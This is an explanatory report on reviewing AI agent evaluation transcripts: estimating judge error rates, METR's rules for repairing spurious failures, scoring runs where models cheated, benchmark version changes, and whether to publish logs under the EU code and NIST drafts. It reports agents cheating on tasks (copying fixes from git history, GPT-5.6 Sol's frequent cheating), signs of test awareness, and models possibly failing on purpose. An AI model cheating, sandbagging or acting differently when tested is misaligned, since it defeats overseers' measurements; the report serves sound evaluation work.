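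This reply is convincing for patterns that are visible in the transcript, such as refusals. It is weaker when the judge has to decide whether an answer key is right, because that can require solving the task. The results above fit this distinction, since the refusal scanner made almost no mistakes while about a third of the flags on the airline tasks were wrong.

The regress ends when people label a sample and measure how often the judge is wrong. A judge with a known error rate can be useful even if the rate is high. Suppose it flags a share $f$ of all runs, and validation shows that it catches a share $r$ of real cases and wrongly flags a share $a$ of the others. The true share of cases is then

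$$\frac{f-a}{r-a}$$

Suppose a judge flags 20% of runs. If it flags $r=90\%$ of the runs that have a problem and $a=10\%$ of those that don't, the best estimate of the share with the problem is $(0.20-a)/(r-a)=0.10/0.80=12.5\%$. This assumes that the error rates from the sample apply to the other transcripts. The estimate can show whether a problem is common, but not which flags are correct, so a person still has to check individual runs to correct their scores.

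### When the reasoning is hidden or unreliable

Models often write out their reasoning before they act, and reviewers rely on it to explain what happened. One of the scanners that Dubois and colleagues provide looks for signs that an agent knows it is being tested and records whether they appear only in its reasoning. If the developer hides the reasoning, the scanner can miss those signs.

Hidden reasoning matters most for failures that come from the agent's disposition, as in the earlier case of o3 and the physics questions. Without the reasoning, reviewers may also be unable to tell whether an agent misunderstood an instruction or ignored it. Faults in the benchmark are easier to diagnose. A missing package appears in the tool results, and reviewers can identify a wrong answer key without knowing what the agent was thinking.

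An agent's visible reasoning doesn't always explain its actions accurately. Dubois and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on this problem by Turpin and colleagues, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. An agent may give a plausible reason for an action when something else in its prompt caused the action. A reviewer should therefore treat the stated reason as a hypothesis to test. For example, if the agent blames a confusing instruction, the evaluator can change the instruction and run the task again.

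The judge model's explanation may also be persuasive without reflecting how the model arrived at its label, so a reviewer should check the passages it cites.

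## Fixing, rerunning and rescoring without biasing the result

Reviewers have some control over an agent's score, since they can raise it by excusing failures generously or keep it low by not looking hard for spurious ones. METR's 2024 guidelines limit this control by having evaluators tune the agent on a development set of tasks and measure the reported score on a separate test set.

On the development set, evaluators can try almost anything. They run the agent, look for the most important causes of failure and work on those first. They fix spurious failures, and train the model or improve the scaffold to deal with tradeoffs and real failures. They can also patch over a type of failure by hand, as long as they do the same on the test set.

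They then run the agent on the test set and read every run that scored below the maximum. They fix the spurious failures and any other types of failure they had already decided to patch. They don't fix real failures, even if reading a transcript gives someone an idea for a better prompt. Using that idea would turn the test set into a second development set, leaving no fresh tasks to check whether the new prompt works in general.

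METR still works roughly this way. It chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures on a small development set, then runs each test task six times. These 1,000 or so runs would in theory take about a day, but an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need fixing and people have to check suspicious runs.

### Three ways to repair a failed run

METR's guidelines give evaluators three options for a spurious failure on the test set:

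| Repair | What it assumes | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the fault and rerun the task | The fix doesn't make the task easier in other ways | The agent gets a second chance that it wouldn't otherwise have had |
| Patch the fault and continue the run | The patch only restores what the fault took away | The patch contains a hint |
| Count the run as a pass | The agent would have succeeded without the fault | The agent would have failed for another reason |

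Rerunning only the failed attempts can raise a score even if the fix does nothing. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing any task, and it passes 50 of 100 runs. An evaluator wrongly labels 20 of the 50 failures as spurious and reruns them. About ten will pass this time, raising the score to about 60%. To avoid this, the evaluator can rerun every attempt at the affected tasks, including the passes, so that luck can also lower the score.

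Patching a long run takes less compute than rerunning it because the agent keeps its earlier work. If a file was missing from the sandbox, adding it gives the agent only what it should have had. Correcting a bad decision is more likely to bias the result, because the agent learns from the correction that the decision was bad. In its GPT-4o experiment, METR limited this hint by rejecting bad actions and letting the model propose its own replacements.

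Counting the run as a pass is the most generous option. Only four of the ten runs METR patched in that experiment succeeded, so counting all ten as passes would have credited six that still failed. Counting a run as a pass is safe if a reviewer has confirmed that the grader rejected correct work, because the agent had already finished the task.

### Which repairs need new runs

Some repairs don't require rerunning the model. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine benchmarks in which models apply written rules to cases such as tax returns. They separate corrections that only require rescoring recorded answers from those that require new answers.

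One scorer deleted decimal points before reading a number, so it read a correct answer of $259,487.13 as 25,948,713. Correcting the scorer raised the share of accepted answers by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models on 96 tax questions. Both versions of the scorer graded the same answers, so random variation between runs can't explain the difference.

In another task, the text given to the model left out the tax rates needed to solve it. Adding the rates creates a new task, and the old answers don't show how a model would answer the new version.

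If the answer key or grader in an agent evaluation was wrong, evaluators can usually rescore the saved work. If they change the instructions, tools, sandbox or limits, they need new runs. They may also need new runs if the grader wrongly accepted an early answer and ended the run, because nobody knows what the agent would have done next.

Sometimes the evidence doesn't support any repair. In PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark for judging whether an agent broke a policy, Xiao and Cai found 279 groups of identical inputs with conflicting answers. Either at least one answer in each group is wrong, or the input lacks information that would explain the difference. The conflict alone doesn't show which answer is right, so Xiao and Cai didn't choose replacements.

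A repaired task needs the same checks as a new one, because a repair can introduce new faults. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) had language models rewrite flawed questions from TruthfulQA, a question-answering benchmark. The share of questions with at least two detected flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but an automatic checker found new flaws in 56% to 68% of the rewritten questions. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) reports that its researchers introduced a bug while repairing an earlier one, and noticed it only when they inspected detailed results.

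### When to stop, and what should cause concern

METR's guidelines let evaluators stop working on the development set once they have fixed or patched all its spurious failures and dealt with every major type of failure. If new types keep appearing after they have dealt with the five most important causes, those five are enough to meet the second condition. The number five is a matter of judgement, but a fixed rule makes it harder for evaluators to stop when the score happens to suit them.

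An outside reviewer can check the work by reading the test transcripts. Each failed run needs a short explanation of what went wrong, and there should be an acceptable reason why the problem remained. For example, the problem may never have appeared on the development set, or the evaluators may have tried to fix it there and failed.

METR also lists warning signs. Several resemble the ones that reviewers use to choose transcripts, such as widely varying scores on one task or failures on easy tasks. Two others concern the evaluators' own work:

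- The agent does much better on the development set than on the test set, which suggests that the evaluators fitted it too closely to the development tasks.
- Its score drops significantly after the evaluators exclude or rerun some of its runs.

The last sign comes from a rule that evaluators must not use their discretion over exclusions and reruns to lower the score. The rule is deliberately one-sided because METR wrote it for tests of dangerous capabilities, where a developer may prefer a low score, and because repairing spurious failures shouldn't normally make an agent look worse.

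With METR's own headline measure, though, it sometimes can. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its results:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In a March 2026 analysis, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the original curve slope more gently, so it dropped to 50% at a longer task length. Repairing spurious failures on short tasks could also lower the time horizon, so evaluators should apply METR's rule to the plain pass rate.

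### Reviewing only the failures

Suppose an agent passes 100 of 200 runs, a score of 50%. Reviewers read the failures and overturn 15 of them, which raises the score to 115 out of 200, or 57.5%. They then read the passes and find 10 that the agent didn't earn. Removing those lowers the score to 105 out of 200, or 52.5%. If they had stopped after reviewing the failures, they would have reported a gain of 7.5 points instead of 2.5.

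Reviewing only failures can raise a score even if the benchmark has no faults. If reviewers wrongly count five of 100 real failures as passes on a 200-task benchmark, the score rises by 2.5 points. Mistakes in reviewing the passes would lower it.

For this reason, METR called its exclusion of seven tasks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max highly biased. In the same evaluation, a monitor based on GPT-5 flagged 27 runs for possible cheating, and METR marked 14 of them as failures. Failing every flagged run automatically would have wrongly failed as many as 13. The monitor had caught 95% of known cheating by other models, so it probably missed few cases of the kinds METR had already seen, but that figure is weaker evidence about new kinds.

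### Dropping tasks because they score low

Removing the lowest numbers from any list raises its average. In a benchmark, this can look like the discovery of hidden ability.

If an agent has a 40% chance of success on each of 50 sound tasks and runs each task five times, it will by luck pass some tasks four or five times and others not at all. If an evaluator drops the 25 lowest-scoring tasks, the average on the rest will be about 57%. Running the remaining tasks again would bring the average back to about 40%. In a real benchmark, some of the dropped tasks would also be harder than the others, and new runs wouldn't reveal the bias from removing them.

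A low score is a good reason to inspect a task, but removing the task requires separate evidence that it is flawed, such as an answer key that contradicts the written policy, as in the τ-bench airline audit.

Wang and colleagues found that removing the tasks flagged by their automatic auditor changed model rankings and raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Some of that gain might come from removing hard tasks, particularly when the auditor has read failed runs. The researchers report testing whether agents' failures explained the extra findings from transcripts.

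Evaluators who remove flawed tasks could compare the change in scores with the change from removing the same number of tasks at random. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* points out that this accounts for sampling variation but doesn't show that the flaws caused the change, because flawed tasks may also differ in content and difficulty. It is more convincing to repair the tasks, keep them in the benchmark and test every model on both the original and repaired versions.

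### Guarding against the result you want

Evaluators should write down what counts as a spurious failure, and how they will handle it, before they see how the repairs affect the score. They may still have to change the rules when a transcript shows something unexpected. *Auditing the Audit* records such changes as lettered amendments to its original plan, so readers can see what changed.

Reviewers also should not know which model they are judging. Suppose a company's model and a competitor's each fail 50 of 100 runs, and all the failures are real. If the company's reviewers excuse 10% of its own model's failures and 2% of the competitor's, its model gains a four-point lead. Removing names and mixing the transcripts helps, although a reviewer may recognise a model by its style.

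Hiding the grader's verdict can also help. Kirgis and colleagues say they withheld it from their judge models in the airline audit and asked them whether each run should have passed. The first step of their rubric refers to the verdict, though, so it isn't clear how strictly they withheld it. But reviewers looking for unearned passes need to know which runs passed.

Every model should get the same repairs, including models whose transcripts nobody has read. METR did this when it dropped the seven tasks for both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5. Dropping them for the newer model alone would have exaggerated its lead. Equal treatment isn't always possible for older models, which their developers may have withdrawn, but if the fault was in the grader, evaluators can still rescore saved runs.

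Finally, evaluators should report the old and new scores together, with the number of changes in each direction. In the earlier example, they would report 50% as graded and 52.5% after review, with 15 failures overturned and 10 passes removed. A reader who distrusts the reviewers can then use the original score.

### Counting passes the agent didn't earn

An agent can also pass by exploiting a fault in the test or breaking the rules of the task. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recommends using language models to search for such runs, because rare cheating is easy to miss in spot checks. People then check what the models find. CAISI started with reviewer models that flagged too much, and used the cases where they disagreed to find unclear rules in its rubric. These models became more reliable when they also received the intended solution.

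Reviewers can enforce a rule fairly only if the agent was told about it. CAISI advises evaluators to state every rule they intend to enforce, and no others. One of its own cybersecurity prompts banned looking up "any additional information" about a vulnerability, although CAISI considered it reasonable to download the program's source code. An agent that obeyed the prompt strictly would have had less information than one that ignored it.

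If violations are rare, CAISI suggests finding the runs that break the rules and discarding them by hand. If they are common, evaluators can add an automatic check that marks those runs as failures. The two treatments give different scores. If an agent passes 60 of 100 runs and ten of those passes break the rules, it scores 50% when the ten count as failures, 56% (50 of 90) when they are discarded, and 60% when they are left as passes.

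Scoring a run as a failure because the agent cheated assumes that the agent couldn't have done the task honestly, which may be wrong. Discarding these runs has the same weakness as excluding refusals, because agents may cheat mostly on tasks they find hard.

The choice had an enormous effect on METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with its standard type of scaffold. It calculated the model's time horizon in three ways, using the same data:

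| How METR counted the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As passes | More than 270 hours | – |

Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so the resulting middle estimate isn't a sensible compromise. The top of that estimate's interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

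METR's curve helps explain why the estimates are so far apart. If a model passes 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of 16-hour tasks, its time horizon is 16 hours. If it instead passes 60% of the 16-hour tasks, the curve puts the horizon at about 50 hours, and if it passes 70%, at about 1,250 hours. METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the higher figures depend on extending the curve far beyond the data.

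METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI and concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

Repairing and rerunning the tasks would give better evidence than choosing how to count the old runs. METR's 2024 guidelines set a stricter standard for correcting spurious passes than spurious failures, because a developer could lower a dangerous-looking score by declaring many passes unearned. They recommend changing and rerunning a task only if a clear bug made it differ from its specification, or if new tests with people show that it is much easier than before. Similarly, evaluators who suspect that a model memorised a task need specific evidence, not just an unusually high score, before they exclude it.

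### Why scores from different versions don't compare

Enough repairs eventually turn a benchmark into a different test. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of its task suite. As mentioned earlier, METR removed 15 tasks and updated 53, mostly to address confusing descriptions, cheating and scoring errors. It also added 73 tasks, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The additions were mainly meant to improve estimates for strong models, and the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31.

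METR then estimated 14 of its 33 earlier models again. The new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error, but they didn't all move in the same direction:

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

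Old scores can't be converted to new ones with a single factor. Comparing o3's new score with GPT-5's old one would put GPT-5 14% ahead, but GPT-5 was 77% ahead when both were scored on the new suite.

The trend changed too. For models released since 2023, the time horizon doubled every 165 days on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one. The two figures cover slightly different sets of models, and METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so part of the apparent acceleration may come from these differences.

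METR had also switched from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to Inspect. To separate the effect of the software from that of the new tasks, it tested five models on the old tasks with both systems. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, perhaps because of differences in the scaffold. On the new tasks, three models had nearly the same time horizons with either system. METR concluded that most of the change in its estimates came from the tasks and from random variation.

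A score can also change even when the tasks stay the same. On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. The suite was still called Time Horizon 1.1, so readers need the date of an estimate as well as the version. Xiao and Cai publish their revisions as a versioned collection, with the evidence for each change and a note on whether it requires new answers. For an agent benchmark, the record should also cover the sandbox, the scaffold, the limits and the analysis code.

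### Bounding a risk and ranking models

How leniently to score doubtful failures depends on the purpose of the score. If an evaluator wants to show that a model is not dangerous, missing an ability is the worse mistake, so doubtful failures should count in the model's favour. METR did this as a check on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It counted the cheating runs as successes, removed the seven problematic tasks and got a time horizon of about 5 hours and 15 minutes, roughly twice its main estimate. METR still considered this result far from concerning, so its conclusion didn't depend on how it scored the disputed runs.

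The same check doesn't help with GPT-5.6 Sol, because the generous estimate is too high and too unreliable to rule much out. An evaluator then needs other evidence or a better test.

Rescoring can bias a ranking if some models' failures are reviewed more generously than others'. Suppose two models each pass 60 of 100 tasks. A developer spends a week reviewing its own model's failures and overturns ten, then spends a day on the competitor's and overturns three. The scores become 70% and 63%, even though the models may be equally good. Both models need the same repairs and the same amount of review.

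Even then, small differences between models mean little. One of the main researchers behind the time-horizon work, writing for METR (2026), says comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the individual estimates, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. But he thinks it hardly matters whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

An evaluator can use one set of runs for both a ranking and a risk assessment by reporting two scores. In the 200-run example, the ranking would use 52.5%, provided every model had the same review. If reviewers couldn't agree on another 12 failures, counting those as passes would give a more cautious figure of 58.5% for the risk assessment. Whether to include the ten unearned passes as well depends on how the agent got them. A shortcut that works only because of a flaw in the test wouldn't help a real attacker, but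 finding it may have taken the skill the evaluator is worried about.

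## Whether results should be published with transcripts

Readers can't check an evaluator's score corrections without seeing the transcripts. If a developer reports that its reviewers overturned ten failures, for example, readers can't tell whether the sandbox was broken or the reviewers were too lenient. Publishing the transcripts would settle many of these doubts, but it would also put the tasks, and often their answers, on the internet, where they may end up in future models' training data.

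### What outsiders can do with the logs

The simplest use of published transcripts is to check the evaluator's labels. Anyone with the 152 transcripts from METR's GPT-4o study, for example, could relabel the mistakes and see how many still count as spurious.

Outsiders can also find faults that the evaluator missed. Kirgis and colleagues describe a 2025 report by Kahn, Kreuk and others that agents working on SWE-bench tasks could sometimes look up the developers' fix, because the project's change history still included later changes. A copied fix passes the same tests as one the agent wrote itself, but the transcript contains the command the agent used to read the history. Anyone with the published transcripts can search the passing runs for such commands without paying for new runs.

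Kirgis and colleagues relied on public logs to compile a list of ways scores can be misleading. They read hundreds of logs from leaderboards including SWE-bench and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and compared the patterns they found with reports from METR, UK AISI and other evaluators.

Old runs are also useful for questions that nobody had asked at the time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes research on whether agents can tell which tasks they will fail, including two findings that a pass rate would not show. On τ-bench, an agent that confidently solved a task looked overconfident if the answer key was wrong. When the researchers kept only tasks with verified keys, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own results. They also had a language model check the transcripts for broken rules, and found that wrong charges and refunds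 were the most common problem across all models.

The correlation method for finding suspicious tasks works best with results from 60 to 80 models, which few evaluators can afford to run as agents. If all evaluators published a pass or fail for every run on the same version of a benchmark, outsiders could pool the results. These results reveal nothing about the content of the tasks, so even evaluators with secret tasks could publish them.

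Users report faults when they can see them, and many of the repairs in Terminal-Bench 2.1 began with their reports, though publishing logs doesn't mean that anyone will read them.

### Leaked tasks and answers

The transcript of a passing run usually contains a complete solution. If it ends up in training data, a later model may pass the task from memory. Suppose a model can solve half of a benchmark's tasks and has memorised the answers to a fifth of all the tasks. It passes all the memorised tasks and half of the others, so it scores 60% instead of 50%.

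Removing the answers before publication may not be enough to prevent inflated scores. NAAIMES advises that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk, but warns that models trained on a benchmark's format may score higher than they would on unfamiliar tests.

This objection is strong for private tasks and weak for public ones. The bugs in SWE-bench come from open-source projects, so models could learn the fixes without seeing a transcript, and OpenAI found that they had. UK AISI's 71 hacking tasks are private, and publishing their logs could reveal the solutions. METR has tried to write tasks that have no solutions on the public web, and it recommends that developers remove documents that may contain solutions from their training data. Including the same unusual string of characters in every published file makes filtering easier, but filtering still depends on developers' cooperation.

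Some testers keep the tasks secret. Defense One (2026) reports that NIST's voluntary AI Technology Evaluation gives models blind data for image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Secrecy protects the test, but a developer whose model did badly would need the tester's help to find out whether a label was wrong.

Encryption and delay are compromises. An encrypted archive with the password posted next to it keeps out web crawlers that collect training data, but not a person who wants the answers. A delay protects the tasks while it lasts, but benchmarks become outdated quickly. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23% to 80% in eight months, so with a two-year delay, the logs would have come out long after anyone needed them to choose a model. It makes more sense to release a task's logs when the evaluator stops using the task.

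Transcripts are also some of the best evidence of contamination. METR's signs of memorisation include long word-for-word quotes from an existing solution, and a working program written on the first try for a task that should take trial and error. Outsiders need the transcripts to check for either sign.

### Dangerous details and personal data

A transcript can contain instructions for doing harm, especially if the agent passed a test of dangerous abilities. UK AISI's account of an international discussion among evaluators lists what to share as an open question, because sharing methods can make concerning capabilities easier to reproduce. The participants thought this was less of a problem for harmless abilities, such as those that public benchmarks test.

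Redacted logs are good enough for finding many broken tools and sandboxes. If a package was missing, for example, a reviewer needs the error message but not the dangerous part of the run. But only a vetted expert with the full transcript can check the answer key of a hazardous task, such as one in biology, because the dangerous part may be what the reviewer has to read.

Personal data is a smaller problem in benchmarks than in real use, because the customers in tests like τ-bench are invented. It matters more when an agent browses live websites, or when a company tests an agent on its own customers' records.

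Kirgis and colleagues recommend anonymising such transcripts, but careless anonymising can hide faults. In the τ-bench task with the wrong passengers, the instructions named Raj Sanchez but the answer key listed Aarav Sanchez. Blacking out both names would hide this mismatch, while replacing them with "Person A" and "Person B" would keep it visible.

### Hidden reasoning and the cost of release

Developers have a commercial reason to keep their models' reasoning secret, because competitors could train on it. An evaluator can leave out the reasoning and publish the commands, tool results and final submission. Most faults in the benchmark would still be visible, but readers would find it much harder to spot a model that failed on purpose.

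Text transcripts are cheap to store. UK AISI's 6,390 attempts had a limit of 2.5 million tokens each. Even if every attempt had produced that much text, at about four characters per token, the total would be about 64 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Screenshots need more space. Redaction is the main expense. There are too many transcripts for people to read, so a language model would have to do most of the redaction, and people would have to check a sample.

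These objections are good reasons to keep some transcripts off the open web. They are much weaker reasons to withhold transcripts from a reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement, and they hardly apply to publishing a list of passes and fails.

### What each form of release lets a reader check

| Form of release | What a reader can check | What a reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
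| Full public logs | Every label, including those on passes | That no runs are missing |
| Encrypted logs with a shared password | The same | The same |
| Delayed logs | The same, but later | The score, until the logs come out |
| Random sample | Roughly how common a problem is | That the draw was random |
| Selected excerpts | That something happened at least once | Any claim about how often it happens |
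| Written summary of each failure | Whether every failure has a reason, and whether similar failures get similar labels | That the summaries are accurate and complete |
| Gated access for outside reviewers | Nothing directly, though the reviewers can check every label | The reviewers' skill and independence |

An accurate summary can still mislead. In UK AISI's study, "The agent worked for 800 messages and did not find the flag" would accurately describe many of model B4's runs, even though those runs consisted almost entirely of refusals.

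Readers can sometimes detect missing runs by counting the transcripts. Nine models with ten attempts at each of 71 tasks, for example, should produce 6,390. If the evaluator publishes a cryptographic hash of every transcript together with the score, anyone who later gets a transcript can check that it hasn't been changed since. An outsider can also draw the random sample from the list of hashes, so that the evaluator doesn't control which transcripts are chosen.

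For a benchmark with public tasks, publishing full logs is the best choice because it does little extra damage. For private tasks, an evaluator could publish the result and hash of every run, release full logs for retired tasks, and let outside reviewers read the rest.

### Why chosen excerpts can't show a rate

Suppose an agent failed 400 runs and 80 of the failures were spurious. The evaluator publishes five excerpts, each showing the agent making an obvious mistake. The evaluator had 320 genuine failures to choose from and could have published the same excerpts if 20 or 200 of the failures had been spurious, so the excerpts are no evidence of how common spurious failures were.

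A random draw is different, because its results depend on the true rate:

| Share of failures that are spurious | Chance that five random failures are all real | Chance that five failures chosen as real are all real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 100% |
| 20% | 33% | 100% |
| 50% | 3% | 100% |

Even an honest evaluator may publish transcripts that aren't typical, because they will pick examples that explain a failure clearly.

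Excerpts are still good evidence that something happened. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a few confirmed incidents may be enough for a safety evaluation, such as one testing whether a coding agent ever deletes a database. One excerpt can also prove that a task is broken if it shows the answer key contradicting the written policy. Other evaluators can then search their own logs for the same problem, which is one reason to share examples. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint paper that does so.

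### Third-party review of failures

The outside review in METR's 2024 guidelines doesn't require publishing anything. Besides checking that each failed test run has an explanation, the reviewer confirms that the evaluators were entitled to leave the failure uncorrected. One acceptable reason is that the failure was real or a tradeoff. The guidelines also accept any of these histories:

- The failure didn't appear on the development set.
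- It was a real failure that the evaluators had tried to fix on the development set, without success.
- It was a tradeoff that they had fixed there, but the fix didn't carry over to the test set.
- It remained after they had dealt with the five biggest causes of failure on the development set.

Under METR's wording, a failure needs either the right label or an acceptable history, so a reviewer could accept any failure labelled real, even if nobody had tried to fix it. METR probably meant to require both the label and the history, since it asks elsewhere for a good-faith effort to fix real failures on the development set.

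A reviewer can't do this with the test transcripts alone. All four histories depend on what happened on the development set, so the reviewer also needs the development runs and a record of what the evaluators changed. NAAIMES recommends keeping such a record, with the reason for each change and its effect on the results. The reviewer should also see the passing runs, to look for unearned passes.

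METR also wants the evaluators to report why the agent fell short in each test run without a top score, list any warning signs and explain whether they are concerning. If they publish this report, readers can count the reasons for failure even without the transcripts.

Outside testers also have reason to keep their tasks secret, because a developer that sees the tasks could train on them. Future of Life Institute (2025) describes arrangements in which one developer doesn't log or keep the testers' inputs or the model's outputs. Testers share prompts and responses where both sides have agreed to it. Otherwise, only the testers can save the transcripts, and if they don't, nobody can check the result later.

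Time is another limit. The same developer gave outside testers at most three to five weeks of continuous access before release. METR's evaluations take at least one to two weeks, which may leave little time to investigate odd failures and rerun the affected tasks.

### What evaluators and developers publish now

Leaderboards are the most open with transcripts. SWE-bench, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have begun to release logs with their scores, according to Kirgis and colleagues, who also read public logs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Publishing logs is less risky for these projects than for most, since many of their tasks are already public.

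METR's reports contain counts of mistakes, descriptions of individual runs and, as with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, scores recalculated under more generous rules. Readers can see from these how much the disputed runs affect the scores, but they need the transcripts to judge who is right about those runs.

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish system cards or model cards with new models. These mostly report scores and describe the tests, sometimes with quoted passages from a run. Kirgis and colleagues complain that developers releasing models ask the public "to trust benchmark results without evidence". This is a little harsh, because a good description of the method is some evidence, but a reader can't use that description to check whether a particular failure was real.

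The developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), says third-party assessments can confirm claims about critical abilities and safeguards, and add independence and expertise. It recommends them "where appropriate", which is a much weaker commitment than making them the default.

### What the EU code requires

The most specific rule about transcripts is in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission (2025) published in July. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office a Model Report on each model that could pose "systemic risk", meaning risks from the most advanced models. The report must include "at least five, random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant model evaluation".

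The samples can be short answers or whole trajectories, and are meant to help others interpret the results independently. The company must also include any trajectory that is important for understanding a risk. The AI Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further random samples. This combination is sensible because the chosen trajectories can show that something dangerous happened, and a large random sample can show how often.

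Five samples are too few to say much about spurious failures. Suppose 80 runs out of 1,000 are spurious failures. The chance that five random runs include none of them is

$$(1-0.08)^5\approx 66\%$$

The AI Office would need 36 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and many more to estimate how common they are. The first five are more useful for learning what an evaluation looks like and deciding whether to ask for more. A company can answer such a request only if it has kept its transcripts, but the code's explicit ten-year rule covers evaluation descriptions and results and doesn't mention full logs.

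The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Companies must give the Office the full report by the time they release the model, with redactions only where national security law requires them. The Office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the company sends an interim report. Companies only have to publish a summary, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary has to describe the results in general terms but doesn't have to include samples.

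The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* also has rules for independent evaluators who test a model after its release. Unless the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed, companies have to give enough evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and the version with the fewest safeguards, along with the model's reasoning where it is available. Companies also promise not to train on the test runs without permission. They can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would significantly increase the risk. An evaluator with this access could therefore see reasoning that the public can't. The code protects the publication of "findings" but doesn't specify whether evaluators may publish the reasoning itself.

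The code is voluntary, and the experts who led its drafting assumed that the rules on systemic risk would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers. Smaller companies can provide less detail. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show compliance with the EU's AI law in other ways, and that the Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026.

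### Other standards

In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidelines. According to Princeton University's comment, the draft includes releasing transcripts as an "emerging practice". The Princeton researchers strongly support this but want NIST to call the release of transcripts a prerequisite for evaluating the safety of agents. They argue that transcripts help others reproduce a result and are also needed to check whether an agent broke rules on the way to a correct answer.

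Two related standards are STREAM, which covers how developers report evaluations, and AEF-1, which covers the access outside evaluators get. An evaluation could do well on one and badly on the other. Readers can't verify the labels from a report, however detailed, and good access helps only the evaluators who have it unless they can report what they found.

### The case for release by default

Kirgis and colleagues want logs to be released by default, with gated access where appropriate, for developers' internal evaluations, major new benchmarks and large leaderboards. They think log analysis isn't standard practice because it takes time and money and evaluators face too few consequences for skipping it.

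Some of their other recommendations would reduce the work involved. They call for shared rules on redaction and access, compatible log formats, and tools that include tested rubrics. They also want benchmark designers to ask the companies that use agents which failures matter most to them.

Their proposal for a public register of known problems with each benchmark would be particularly useful. Such findings are currently scattered across papers, blog posts and social media, which is why two teams audited the τ-bench airline tasks separately. The second audit was a valuable check on the first, but most evaluators would prefer to use an existing list of broken tasks than spend weeks compiling their own.

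The researchers expect benchmark creators and developers to object over contamination, trade secrets and privacy. They reply that anonymisation and gated access can solve these problems. This is convincing for privacy, but anonymising a transcript doesn't hide the answer to a task, so preventing contamination depends almost entirely on gated access. Someone then has to decide who gets access. A developer that picks its own reviewers can avoid the strict ones, and a benchmark's maintainers may hesitate to give private logs to researchers at a company whose models they test.

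Kirgis and colleagues also discuss the objection that only outcomes matter. On this view, if an agent succeeds through a shortcut that the designers didn't expect, that could count as a sign of ability, and there would be less reason to publish how it succeeded. They reply that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere. The SWE-bench case supports them, because the fix for a new bug isn't in the project's history yet.

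Several of these researchers work for organisations that build log analysis tools, including Transluce and Meridian Labs, so they have an interest in making log analysis standard practice. Readers may want to be cautious about their claim that it is cheap compared with running more evaluations. But the argument for releasing logs doesn't depend on that claim, because an evaluator who can't afford a thorough review can still let others do one.
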